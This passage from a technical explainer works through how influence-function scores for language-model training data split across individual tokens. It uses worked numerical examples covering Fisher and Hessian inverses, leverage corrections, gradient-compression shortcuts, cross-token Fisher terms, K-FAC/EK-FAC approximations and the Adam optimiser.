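| Component | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the other two components are positive. The model therefore learned to represent these squares because of predictions at other tokens. Probes also decode these squares less accurately than squares that do affect the next move, as expected if the former lack direct training signal.

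Blocking the pre-cached signal during training, which Wu and colleagues call myopic training, shows more directly that the signal matters. In the running example, it would remove the top-right cell and leave a score of 5. Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which the model has to add up sine values of ten earlier inputs. In the version where every answer needed this sum, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.0074 and myopic training reached 1.26, no better than always answering zero.

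The results on ordinary text are less consistent. Wu and colleagues found little sign of pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, and more in a model of 2.8 billion parameters. But when Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories, blocking the signal raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Blocking barely affected most of the features they probed, such as parts of speech, so the increase in loss must come from something less local than basic grammar. The two teams used different models and texts, which may explain the disagreement.

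A test on Gemma 2, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, suggests that position shares and predicted-token shares may also differ more in some kinds of text than in others. Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next-token prediction. Features related to code and other formal text were more likely to have extreme ratios between the two effects, in both directions. The test covers only the finished model, not its training.

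### Deleting a word from the text

Someone who sees "cat" highlighted may want to know what would happen if the training text lacked that word. Neither split answers this, because removing either share, or both, still leaves "cat" in the text the model reads before it predicts "sat". Dropping the loss term for "cat" removes its predicted-token share and lowers the score from 8 to 5. Blocking the gradient to the weights at the position of "cat" instead removes its position share and lowers the score from 8 to 6. Doing both lowers it to 3.

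Deleting the word leaves "the sat", where the model must predict "sat" right after "the". This new prediction has its own gradient, which the table doesn't determine. If that gradient were (2, −1), the shortened text would score 0, and if it were (4, 2), the score would still be 8. The input-token score comes closer to measuring the effect of deletion because it is based on a change to what the model reads. But that change is a slight rescaling of an embedding, and even an embedding of zeros occupies a position.

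The effect of deleting a phrase depends on where it appears in the text. Grosse and colleagues scored edited texts about invented facts, so that the model had to learn a new association. The query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Training sentences that gave the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded, and removing the name reduced the influence to nearly zero. Sentences that gave the name first had much less influence, and removing the office from them made essentially no difference.

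Order had a similar effect on translations. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. When the Mandarin came first in each pair, the influence was 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for a passage in Mandarin alone.

To find how a deletion changes the score, we therefore have to edit the text and score it again. This takes fairly little compute, because the demanding calculation for the query is done only once. The new score is still a local estimate around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues caution that real training might transfer knowledge between word orders in ways that influence functions miss.

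## Does an inverse Hessian or Fisher matrix break the split?

Not if every token goes through the same matrix. Influence functions replace q·g with q·M⁻¹g, where M is the Hessian or a stand-in for it. A common stand-in is the Fisher matrix, which is the average outer product of the log-likelihood gradient with itself when the model samples the text. (An outer product is the table of every entry of one list times every entry of another.) Multiplying by a fixed matrix is a linear operation, so

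q·M⁻¹(g_1 + g_2) = q·M⁻¹g_1 + q·M⁻¹g_2

and token t's share is q·M⁻¹g_t, apart from a constant in front such as the learning rate or 1/n.

In the running example, let M have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so M⁻¹q = (0, 1). Token 1's share is 0×3 + 1×0 = 0 and token 2's is 0×1 + 1×2 = 2. The whole sequence's score is 0×4 + 1×2 = 2, which equals the sum of the shares.

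Because M is symmetric, q·M⁻¹g equals (M⁻¹q)·g. A score with a fixed matrix is therefore a plain dot product with M⁻¹q as the query gradient instead of q, so the sum property, removal additivity and independence of shares all carry over. The shares add up for any invertible M, just as they do for any q. However, the matrix can change the shares a great deal. They were 3 and 5 without it, but token 1's share is now zero because its gradient is nonzero only for the first weight, where M⁻¹q is zero.

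Grosse and colleagues compute each position's share this way. They approximate the curvature once per model. The approximation ignores curvature between different weight matrices, so the score also splits by layer. They show one influential sequence as a grid of layers by 512 tokens, and the grid's entries sum to the sequence's score.

Other methods apply the square root of the inverse to each gradient. *Under the Influence* (2026) multiplies both gradients by M^(−1/2), so their dot product includes the full M⁻¹. For the M above, in coordinates along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), this turns token 1's gradient into (1.225, 2.121). Token 2's gradient and the query both become (1.225, −0.707). The two tokens' dot products with the query are still 0 and 2. The method then scales each result to length 1, a separate step that depends on the whole sequence.

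### Refitting the matrix after dropping a token

M is computed from the training data, which usually includes the tokens we want to score. The loss is a sum over tokens, so its matrix of second derivatives is also a sum over tokens. But the inverse of a sum is not the sum of the inverses. For example, 1/(2 + 3) is 0.2, while 1/2 + 1/3 is about 0.83. Dropping a token removes both its gradient and its curvature, and losing the curvature changes the inverse for every remaining token.

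Suppose that the rest of the training data contributes the identity matrix I to M and each token contributes the outer product of its own gradient:

M = I + g_1g_1ᵀ + g_2g_2ᵀ

(Some versions of the Fisher matrix also contain cross terms such as g_1g_2ᵀ.) M then has the rows (11, 2) and (2, 5), and M⁻¹q = (1/51, 20/51). If we refit M after dropping a token, the scores are:

| Tokens kept | Token 1's share | Token 2's share | Score |
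|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.059 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| Token 1 only | 0.300 | none | 0.300 |
| Token 2 only | none | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The shares add up in every row, so the sum property still holds. Independence fails, because token 1's share rises fivefold when we drop token 2. Removal additivity also fails. Dropping token 1 lowers the score by 0.029 and dropping token 2 lowers it by 0.563, for a total of 0.592, but dropping both lowers it by 0.863.

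### The size of the effect

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after adding or subtracting one outer product. We can derive what we need from it in a few lines. Write s_t for token t's share under the full M. After we drop token k, the matrix is M − g_kg_kᵀ, and the new version of M⁻¹q is the list x that solves

Mx − g_k(g_k·x) = q

Multiplying by M⁻¹ and rearranging gives

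x = M⁻¹q + (g_k·x) M⁻¹g_k

The unknown number g_k·x appears on the right. To find it, take the dot product of both sides with g_k:

g_k·x = s_k + (g_k·x) h_k, so g_k·x = s_k / (1 − h_k)

where h_k = g_k·M⁻¹g_k. Finally, taking the dot product of x with another token's gradient g_t gives that token's new share:

new share of t = s_t + s_k c / (1 − h_k)

where c = g_k·M⁻¹g_t. Statisticians call h_k the leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature along its own gradient the token supplies. The number c measures the overlap between the two tokens. When we drop token 2 in the example, token 1's share becomes 3/51 + (41/51)(3/51)/(10/51) = 0.300, as in the table.

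A large training set makes the change small because the leverages of all the tokens share a limited total. Let F be the sum of the tokens' outer products and let the rest of M be damping, a constant λ on the diagonal that keeps the inverse stable. The leverages then add up to

tr(F(F + λI)⁻¹)

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, use this quantity, known as the effective dimension, for a different purpose described below. A direction in which F has curvature μ contributes μ/(μ + λ), so the total roughly counts the directions in which the data outweigh the damping. It can't exceed the number of weights. In the example, the leverages are 0.882 and 0.804, which make 1.69 out of a possible 2.

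Average leverage therefore falls as tokens are added, once the effective dimension grows more slowly than the data. A token with small leverage also has small overlaps, since the squares of token k's overlaps with all other tokens add up to at most h_k(1 − h_k). If the rest of the data contributed 1,000 times the identity instead of the identity, dropping token 2 would raise token 1's share by only 0.5 percent. Pretraining on trillions of tokens should be close to this case for most tokens. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may not be, and even in a large dataset an unusual token can have high leverage.

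When a phrase is repeated many times, tests that drop one token at a time would find almost no interaction. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times, with the same gradient of length 1 each time, and the other data add a curvature of 10 in that direction, for a total of 110. Dropping one occurrence lowers the total to 109, so the other shares rise by less than 1 percent. Dropping 99 lowers it to 11, so the last occurrence's share rises tenfold.

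### Rescaled influence functions

The table above compares single steps that use a refitted matrix. Influence functions are supposed to predict the result of retraining, where the matrix matters even more. After we remove a set of tokens, the remaining loss has only the curvature of the remaining data. One Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to that loss, lowers the query by

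q·(M without the removed tokens)⁻¹(sum of the removed gradients)

and this is exact when the loss is quadratic. In the example, removing both tokens leaves the identity matrix, so the predicted fall is q·g = 8. The fixed matrix predicts 0.863. For a single token, Sherman–Morrison turns the Newton prediction into s_k/(1 − h_k), which is 0.5 for token 1 and 4.1 for token 2. These add up to 4.6, not 8.

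The fixed matrix is still right for a very small reduction in a token's weight in the loss, because an influence function is a derivative. Removing a fraction ε of the token's loss term multiplies the effect of that fraction by 1/(1 − εh_k). For token 1, this correction is under 1 percent when ε is 0.01, but dropping the token completely (ε = 1) multiplies the effect by 8.5.

As a compromise, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) computes the Newton prediction for each training example separately and adds the results. This restores additivity by construction and takes little extra computation in models where the factor 1/(1 − h) has a simple formula. In the example, it gives 4.6 for removing both tokens, which is much better than 0.863 but omits the interaction between them.

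They tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier, using image, text and audio inputs. They removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training set and refitted the classifier each time. The rescaled predictions were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions usually predicted changes that were too small. The gap closed when there were many more examples than input features, or when strong regularisation supplied curvature that removing examples could not reduce. Both results fit the leverage formula.

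The factor 1/(1 − h) is always at least 1, so the ordinary scores tend to be too small. If the factor is similar for most examples, the scores keep roughly the right order, which helps explain why Koh, Ang and colleagues found that summed scores correlated well with group effects despite large errors. But on a dataset of cat and dog photos, the factors differed enough that ordinary influence functions ranked groups in the wrong order. The factors could vary even more across tokens. If each token's curvature is the outer product of its gradient with itself, leverage grows with the size of the gradient, and surprising tokens have much larger gradients than predictable ones.

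A follow-up, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, works out how the errors scale. The theory covers logistic regression on n examples with d random features, where k examples are removed at random and both k and d are far below √n. Up to logarithmic factors, the average gap between the fixed-matrix and Newton estimates of the weights is

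(k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n²

while the Newton estimate's own error is about kd/n². When d is much larger than k, the gap is therefore about √(d/k) times the Newton error. With 400 features and 4 removed examples, this ratio is about 10. Doubling the training set divides both errors by about four.

For large random removals, the rescaled scores need another correction. Removing k of n examples leaves about (n − k)/n of the curvature, so Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the sum by n/(n − k), which is 1.25 when a fifth of the data is removed. This factor depends on k, so the predicted effect of removing two groups together is not the sum of their separate predicted effects. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe the result as additive, and it does rank groups of equal size by the sum of their individual scores.

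Neither paper tests tokens or trains a neural network. A token's exact Hessian in a language model is also not a single outer product. If it is a sum of a few outer products, the Woodbury formula, which generalises Sherman–Morrison, gives the corresponding correction.

### Which shortcuts keep the split?

Large models require further approximations to the inverse and to the gradients, which take too much space to store in full for every training sequence. Approximating the query gradient can't break the split, because the result is still one fixed list of numbers. Approximating the training gradient preserves the split only if the approximation is linear, meaning that approximating g_1 + g_2 gives the same result as approximating g_1 and g_2 separately and adding the results.

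The following table applies several shortcuts to the example, with the rows of M again (2, 1) and (1, 2):

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum of shares | Score of whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random projection | 1.500 | 1.500 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| Two Richardson steps on the training gradient | 0.750 | 1.625 | 2.375 | 2.375 |
| One conjugate-gradient step on the query gradient | 1.071 | 1.786 | 2.857 | 2.857 |
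| One conjugate-gradient step on the training gradient | 1.500 | 1.786 | 3.286 | 2.857 |
| One-bit storage of the training gradient | 0.866 | 1.866 | 2.732 | 1.000 |

**Random projection** multiplies every gradient by the same wide matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter vector. Projection is linear, so the tokens' shares still add up. Liu and colleagues can project each token's activation and backward signal separately, because the sum of the projected pieces equals the projected gradient.

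The table's row uses P = (1, 1), which replaces each gradient with the sum of its entries. The other equally likely choice of signs, P = (1, −1), gives shares of −1.5 and 0.5. Without M, the two projections would average to the correct shares of 3 and 5. With M, they average to 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 2, because projection also changes the matrix that we invert.

Hu and colleagues study this problem in general. Without damping, the projected gradients need at least as many entries as F has independent directions, which in a large model can be about the number of training examples. With damping, a number of entries proportional to the effective dimension is enough. Their main guarantees cover gradients that are combinations of the ones used to build F. If F is built from whole-sequence gradients, a single token's gradient need not be such a combination, so a projection can distort the token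 shares even when it preserves the sequence's score well.

**Iterative solvers** approximate M⁻¹b for some gradient b without forming the inverse. Richardson's method repeatedly adds a fixed multiple (1/4 in the table) of the remaining error, b − Mx, to the current answer x. If x starts at zero, it stays linear in b at every step, so the shares still add up if we stop early, though they are inaccurate. LiSSA, a similar method often used to compute influence functions, estimates the curvature from random batches of data. If we drew fresh batches for each token's gradient, the shares would add up only on average.

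The conjugate gradient method instead chooses each step to suit b. Its first step from zero gives

x = b (b·b) / (b·Mb)

where the fraction differs between tokens. Cockayne, Ipsen and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Iterative Methods for Linear Systems*, accordingly classify the method as nonlinear, and *A Bayesian Conjugate Gradient Method* (2018) notes that its search directions also depend on b. In the example, a second step would reach the exact answer and restore the split, but with billions of weights one always stops early. The remedy is to run the solver on the query. This is also far cheaper, as Grosse and colleagues point out, because there are usually few queries and many training sequences.

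By the same rule, **compressing** the query gradients doesn't affect the split. Grosse and colleagues apply the inverse to each query gradient, then approximate the result with a rank-32 matrix (a sum of 32 outer products). This introduces negligible error in a model with 52 billion parameters and lets them keep hundreds of queries in memory. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that rounding query gradients to 8 bits hardly changed the ranking of training examples.

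*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies low-rank compression to the training gradients to speed up queries. In one test, loading stored gradients took 96 percent of the query time, and storing a single outer product per layer cut the total from 211 seconds to 11. But the best low-rank approximation of a sum generally differs from the sum of the terms' best low-rank approximations. Suppose a layer has a 2-by-2 table of weights, and token 1's gradient has only a 3 in the top-left corner while token 2's has only a 2 in the bottom-right. Each gradient is already a single outer product, so compressing them separately loses nothing. Compressing their sum to one outer product keeps the 3 and deletes the 2, so token 2 no longer contributes to the sequence's score.

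One-bit storage discards more information. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) first applies a linear projection, then keeps only the sign of each entry and one scale per layer, the average absolute value. It leaves the query at full precision. The table's last row stores the gradients this way after multiplying them by M^(−1/2). The sequence gradient becomes (2.449, 1.414), is stored as (1.932, 1.932), and scores 1. Token 2's gradient is stored as (0.966, −0.966), but the stored sequence gradient has no negative entry.

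Compression loses little accuracy when ranking whole sequences. On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per example than rival compression methods did with 1,536. On a model with 7 billion parameters, storing the same number of entries at one bit or 16 bits each gave similar rankings. It is therefore sensible to search with the compressed gradients, then recompute the full gradients of the few highest-scoring sequences and split those by token.

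## When does the Fisher matrix contain cross-token terms?

In the refitting example, M contained one outer product for each token. A backward pass normally returns only the sequence gradient, so it is easier to use the outer product of that sum with itself. For two tokens, this is

g gᵀ = (g_1 + g_2)(g_1 + g_2)ᵀ = g_1g_1ᵀ + g_2g_2ᵀ + g_1g_2ᵀ + g_2g_1ᵀ

The last two terms, which multiply the gradients of different tokens, are the cross terms. A sequence of 512 tokens has 512 same-token terms and 261,632 cross terms.

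In the running example, the same-token terms add up to a matrix with the rows (10, 2) and (2, 4). The cross terms add (6, 6) and (6, 0), which makes (16, 8) and (8, 4). With a damping of 1 on the diagonal, the shares are:

| Matrix | Token 1 | Token 2 | Score of whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-token terms only | 0.059 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| With cross terms | −1.571 | 1.952 | 0.381 |

Each pair of shares sums exactly to its total, as it would for any fixed matrix. But token 1 now appears harmful, although its gradient and the query are unchanged.

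The query gradient (1, 2) is the sum of (1.6, 0.8), which lies along g, and (−0.6, 1.2), which is perpendicular to g. The matrix g gᵀ has a curvature of 20 along g and none perpendicular to it. With a damping of 1, the inverse therefore divides the first part by 21 and leaves the second unchanged. The second part contributes −1.8 to token 1's share and 1.8 to token 2's. These contributions always cancel in the total because the tokens' gradients sum to g. With a damping of 0.1, the shares would be about −17.8 and 18.2, but the total would still be only 0.398.

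Refitting the matrix after dropping one token leaves no cross terms, so token 1 alone scores 0.300 and token 2 alone scores 0.833, as before. Dropping token 2 therefore lowers the score by 0.081, and dropping token 1 raises it by 0.452. These effects add up to a rise of 0.371, but dropping both tokens lowers the score by 0.381.

### Why the cross terms cancel in the model's own text

The Fisher matrix is an average over text that the model samples. Take a token t and a later token s. Once we fix all the text before s, g_t is fixed too, and only g_s still varies. Its average over the possible next tokens is zero because their probabilities always sum to 1, which is also why a constant baseline has no effect on the average update. Therefore

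E[g_t g_sᵀ] = E[g_t E[g_sᵀ | text before s]] = 0

where E means the average over sampled texts. Transposing this covers the opposite order, so every cross term averages to zero and the Fisher matrix of a sequence is

F = Σ_t E[g_t g_tᵀ]

Token s may depend heavily on token t, as long as the model samples token s from its own probabilities.

For a check by hand, suppose that at each position the model gives equal probabilities to the actual token and one alternative. The two gradients must average to zero, so the alternatives have gradients of (−3, 0) and (−1, −2). If the second position has the same two options whichever token comes first, the model writes four texts equally often:

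| Sampled text | Sequence gradient | Rows of its outer product |
|---|---|---|
| Both actual tokens | (4, 2) | (16, 8) and (8, 4) |
| Actual token, then alternative | (2, −2) | (4, −4) and (−4, 4) |
| Alternative, then actual token | (−2, 2) | (4, −4) and (−4, 4) |
| Both alternatives | (−4, −2) | (16, 8) and (8, 4) |
| Average | (0, 0) | (10, 2) and (2, 4) |

The average equals the sum of the same-token terms. The shares of 0.059 and 0.804 therefore come from this model's true Fisher matrix plus damping, and the shares of −1.571 and 1.952 come from an estimate based on one text.

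The result predates large language models and comes from research on natural policy gradients, which multiply a reinforcement learning update by the inverse Fisher matrix. In *Covariant Policy Search*, Bagnell and Schneider (2003) derived their matrix from the probability distribution over whole paths, which are sequences of situations and actions. An earlier method had averaged the Fisher matrices of individual decisions, and it was unclear whether that average was a true Fisher matrix. In *Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Robotics*, Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal (2003) proved that it is, in the limit of very long paths.

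Their proof uses second derivatives and never has to handle a cross term. Differentiating the statement that probabilities sum to 1 twice gives

E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ] = −E[∇²log p]

where ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. The log-probability of a path is a sum over steps, so its second derivatives are also a sum over steps. Applying the identity to the whole path, splitting the sum, and applying the identity again to each step gives the result.

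Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, write out the sum for a path of fixed length and credit both 2003 papers with introducing Fisher matrices of paths. Raykov and Veiga (2026) give the full proof by cross terms in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*. GFlowNets build objects step by step and learn to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. Their theorem allows paths of varying length but requires that the set of possible choices not depend on the weights.

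A language model with a length limit meets these conditions if it samples from its full distribution. Sampling only from the most likely tokens violates them, because the weights determine which tokens qualify. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program always picks the more likely one. The slope of that token's log-probability with respect to its logit is then always 0.2, so its average is not zero.

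The proof also assumes that the weights affect a path only through the model's own choices. Dieker, Hackman and colleagues (2026), in *QPLEX Decision Processes*, study queues where this is false. The chance that a queue moves from one state to another depends on the current distribution of states, which depends on earlier policy parameters. The Fisher matrix then has extra blocks that link the parameters of different time steps. In text generation, the chosen token is added to the text, so this dependence doesn't arise.

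The shares can depend on each other even without cross terms. The refitted M had none, but dropping token 2 raised token 1's share fivefold. Raykov and Veiga point out that the Fisher matrix would split into separate blocks if each situation had its own parameters, but a network that shares weights across situations generally has a dense one.

### Human-written text

People don't choose words according to the model's probabilities, so g_s need not average to zero given the text before it. A cross term then has a nonzero average if the earlier token's gradient is correlated with the model's errors on later tokens.

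In the example, suppose that writers use the actual token and the alternative equally often at each position, as the model predicts. But 90 percent of the time, they use both actual tokens or both alternatives, a dependence the model doesn't capture. The average outer product of the sequence gradient then has rows (14.8, 6.8) and (6.8, 4). With a damping of 1, the shares are −0.788 and 1.252, which sum to 0.464. Token 1's share is negative even with unlimited data, and even though the model predicts the right overall frequency for every word.

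The average outer product on actual text is the empirical Fisher. It can be wrong even for a single token. Suppose there are two options and the one in the text has probability p. The slope with respect to its logit is 1 − p, so the empirical Fisher's entry is (1 − p)², while the true Fisher's entry is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The empirical value is 99 times too small for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 99 times too large for a token with a probability of 0.01. An inverse empirical Fisher therefore tends to shrink the shares of surprising tokens too much and those of predictable tokens too little.

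Kunstner, Hennig and Balles (2019) argued in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher doesn't generally capture the curvature of the loss. They also thought practical training was unlikely to meet the conditions under which the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher. Grosse and colleagues cite this work as a reason to avoid the empirical version.

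Grosse and colleagues instead feed the model real text and sample a label for the next token at each position from the model's own probabilities. These labels usually differ from the real next tokens, but they are not added to the text, so the contexts remain those of the training data. Once the text is fixed, the labels are independent and each label's gradient averages to zero, so the cross terms between different predictions cancel on average. If the loss is summed over tokens, the resulting matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian by treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights.

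### Small samples

Even with text or labels sampled from the model, the cross terms cancel only on average. For example, if each of T tokens has a slope of +1 or −1 at random along one direction in weight space, the same-token terms add up to T, which is the correct curvature. The cross terms average to zero but have a standard deviation of about 1.4T, so a single text can give a very poor estimate. Averaging over 200 texts reduces the standard deviation to a tenth of the true curvature.

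Leaving out the cross terms removes this noise completely. Raykov and Veiga do so in their sampling estimate, which adds up one outer product per step. In a language model, leaving them out requires separating the token gradients, which takes more work than using their sum.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the rollouts often come from a slightly older version of the model. Suppose the old model gave two options equal probabilities and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The new slopes with respect to the first option's logit are 0.4 and −0.6, which average to −0.1 on the old samples. Raykov and Veiga weight each rollout by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The weights in this example are 1.2 and 0.8, and they bring the average back to zero. But the weights can become extreme for long rollouts. If the new model gives each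 of 1,000 tokens 1.01 times the probability the old model did, the rollout's weight is about 21,000.

The effect of an error in the matrix depends on the error's size relative to the existing curvature. Raykov and Veiga prove a bound on this effect. Let ρ be the largest fraction by which the error changes the damped curvature in any direction. If ρ is below 1, the inverse-multiplied gradient changes by at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times its original length, measured in the norm defined by the original damped matrix. Adding the cross terms in the example gives a ρ of 0.90, so the bound is about 9 times the original length. The actual change is 2.5 times that length.

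If the rest of the training data contributed 1,000 times the identity instead of the identity, ρ would be about 0.01 and the change would be at most about 1 percent. So the cross terms of one sequence matter little in a large dataset. But cross terms that repeat across sequences, such as those from the missed word pairing above, grow along with the rest of the matrix, so adding more data doesn't remove them.

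### Advantage-weighted gradients

In reinforcement learning, the gradients at hand are usually A_t g_t, with the advantage already included. If we build the matrix from these, a cross term averages to

E[A_t A_s g_t g_sᵀ]

An advantage usually depends on a reward that arrives after the last token, so it is still correlated with g_s given the text before s. The argument for zero cross terms then fails, even when the current model wrote the text.

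Cross-token terms can remain even with a perfect critic, whose advantage for each token depends only on the text up to and including that token. For a token t earlier than s, the text before s fixes A_t g_t, but A_s g_s still varies with the choice at s. Its average is the direction that policy-gradient training follows to improve that choice, so it is zero only where changing the choice would bring no improvement.

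With GRPO, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage A, so the factor in the cross term is A². In the example, suppose the reward is 1 if the second token is the actual one and 0 if it is the alternative. Without a baseline, half of g_1g_2ᵀ remains on average after the first actual token. A baseline of 0.5 gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, whose squares are equal, so the cross terms cancel again. This cancellation depends on the two tokens being equally likely. If the probability of success and the baseline were both 0.8, the advantages would be 0.2 and −0.8. Each failure would then have 16 times the weight of a success, and the cross terms would not cancel.

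The natural policy gradient of Peters and colleagues avoids the problem by computing the Fisher matrix from the plain gradients of the log-probabilities, without rewards. The advantages affect only the policy gradient. The same choice works for attribution, where the training gradient can be weighted by its advantage without adding that weight to the matrix.

### K-FAC and weights shared across positions

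Even a Fisher matrix without cross terms is far too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces that block with two smaller matrices that have two million entries in total. In a simple network, the gradient for one example is b aᵀ, where a is the activation and b is the backward signal. K-FAC averages a aᵀ over examples to get a matrix A, and b bᵀ to get a matrix S. It then approximates each entry of the block as an entry of A times an entry of S, which would be exact if activations and backward signals were independent. Multiplying a layer's gradient V by the inverse of the approximate block only requires computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

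In a transformer, a layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each position. Grosse and colleagues remove the cross terms between predicted tokens by sampling labels, but they still have to deal with correlations between positions. The zero-mean argument doesn't apply to positions, because gradients from one prediction flow back to several of them.

Splitting by position introduces cross terms that the split by predicted token doesn't have. In the running example, predicting "sat" contributes (3, 0) at "the" and (−2, 2) at "cat". When the sampled label changes from "sat" to the alternative, both contributions change sign, so their product stays the same. The cross terms between positions therefore average to (3, 0)(−2, 2)ᵀ plus its transpose, which is a matrix with rows (−12, 6) and (6, 0). The same-position terms average to a matrix with rows (22, −4) and (−4, 4). Adding the two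 matrices again gives the true Fisher matrix, with rows (10, 2) and (2, 4).

Grosse and colleagues illustrate the problem with two extremes. If the contributions of T positions are independent with zero mean, the curvature is T times that of one position. If they are identical, their sum is T times as large, so its outer product is T² times as large. For 512 tokens, the factors are 512 and 262,144. A correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of positions in some direction would make the factor 512 + 512 × 511 × 0.01, or about 3,128, which is about six times the value for independent positions.

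No single scaling factor can correct this, because the correlation probably varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues expect directions for grammatical roles to be largely independent across tokens, and directions for a text's topic to have long-range correlations. Treating positions as independent would underestimate the curvature in the topic directions. The inverse would then be too large in those directions and would exaggerate the shares of tokens whose gradients point along them.

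Earlier versions of K-FAC for convolutional and recurrent networks handled weight sharing with extra statistical assumptions. Grosse and colleagues weren't sure that these were justified for transformers. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, also from 2023, by Eschenhagen and colleagues, describes two general versions of K-FAC for shared weights. "Expand" treats the positions as separate examples, and "reduce" combines them before forming the two matrices.

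Grosse and colleagues use eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC). They first fit A and S as if the positions were independent. The eigenvectors of these matrices define perpendicular directions in weight space, and K-FAC assigns each one a curvature. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces the curvatures. To compute the new ones, it sums each sampled gradient over all positions, measures the sum's component along each direction, and averages the squared component across samples. The new curvatures therefore include the correlations between positions. Damping is then simple because it adds the same constant to each curvature.

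We can follow these steps in the example, with a damping of 1. The layer has one output, so S is a single number. The activations (1, 0) and (−1, 1) give a sum of a aᵀ with the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The average squared backward signals are 18 at "the" and 4 at "cat", or 11 overall, and K-FAC multiplies the two results. The shares below belong to the predicted tokens:

| Matrix before damping | Rows | Token 1 | Token 2 | Score of whole sequence |
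|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | (10, 2) and (2, 4) | 0.059 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| K-FAC, positions treated as independent | (22, −11) and (−11, 11) | 0.658 | 0.955 | 1.613 |
| EK-FAC | (6.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 7.2) | 0.348 | 0.592 | 0.940 |

K-FAC's curvatures along its two directions are 28.8 and 4.2, and EK-FAC corrects them to about 6.6 and 7.4. This correction brings the sequence's score within 9 percent of the correct value, but token 1's share is still about six times too large. The true matrix has an entry of about 3.6 linking the two directions, which EK-FAC sets to zero.

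Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The correction gives unbiased estimates of the curvature along each chosen direction, but it can miss large terms between directions if the correlations between tokens don't align with those directions. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as the much slower LiSSA method at estimating the influence of whole training examples. That is good evidence that the totals are accurate, but the two-token case shows that each token's share can be badly wrong even when the total is nearly correct.

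## What do Adam and Muon do to the split?

An influence function can rescale gradients with a fixed matrix. Adam and Muon also rescale gradients, but they compute the scaling during training, partly from the gradient they are about to apply, so one token can change how far another token moves the weights.

Adam, for years the standard optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight:

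m = β₁ m_old + (1 − β₁) g

v = β₂ v_old + (1 − β₂) g²

new weights = old weights + η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The squares, roots and divisions apply to each weight separately. The momentum m averages recent gradients, and v averages their squares. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. After k steps, m̂ is m/(1 − β₁^k) and v̂ is v/(1 − β₂^k). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Typically β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.999, or 0.95 when pretraining language models.

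The momentum is linear in the gradient, so it splits by token. The squared gradient doesn't, because each weight has

g² = (g_1 + g_2)² = g_1² + g_2² + 2 g_1 g_2

In the running example, g² is (16, 4), the sum of (9, 0) from token 1, (1, 4) from token 2, and (6, 0) from the cross term. The entries of g² are the diagonal entries of g gᵀ, so Adam includes cross terms in the same way as a Fisher estimate built from whole-sequence gradients. Adam squares the gradient of the whole batch, so its cross terms also link tokens from different sequences.

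### The first step

On the first step, the corrections make m̂ equal to g and v̂ equal to g². If we ignore ε, the step is g/|g|, which is the sign of each entry of g. The gradient (4, 2) gives a step of (1, 1), and the query gains 1×1 + 2×1 = 3.

We can divide this gain between the tokens by freezing the denominator. We compute the divisor (4, 2) from the full gradient, then divide each token's gradient by it. Token 1 contributes (0.75, 0), which is worth 0.75, and token 2 contributes (0.25, 1), which is worth 2.25. The shares add up to exactly 3 because a frozen denominator acts as a fixed diagonal matrix.

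Dropping tokens gives different numbers. Without token 1, the gradient is (1, 2), whose signs are still (1, 1), so the query's gain stays at 3. Without token 2, the gradient is (3, 0) and the step is (1, 0), so the query's gain falls by 2, to 1. The same two calculations give the gain from each token alone, which is 1 for token 1 and 3 for token 2.

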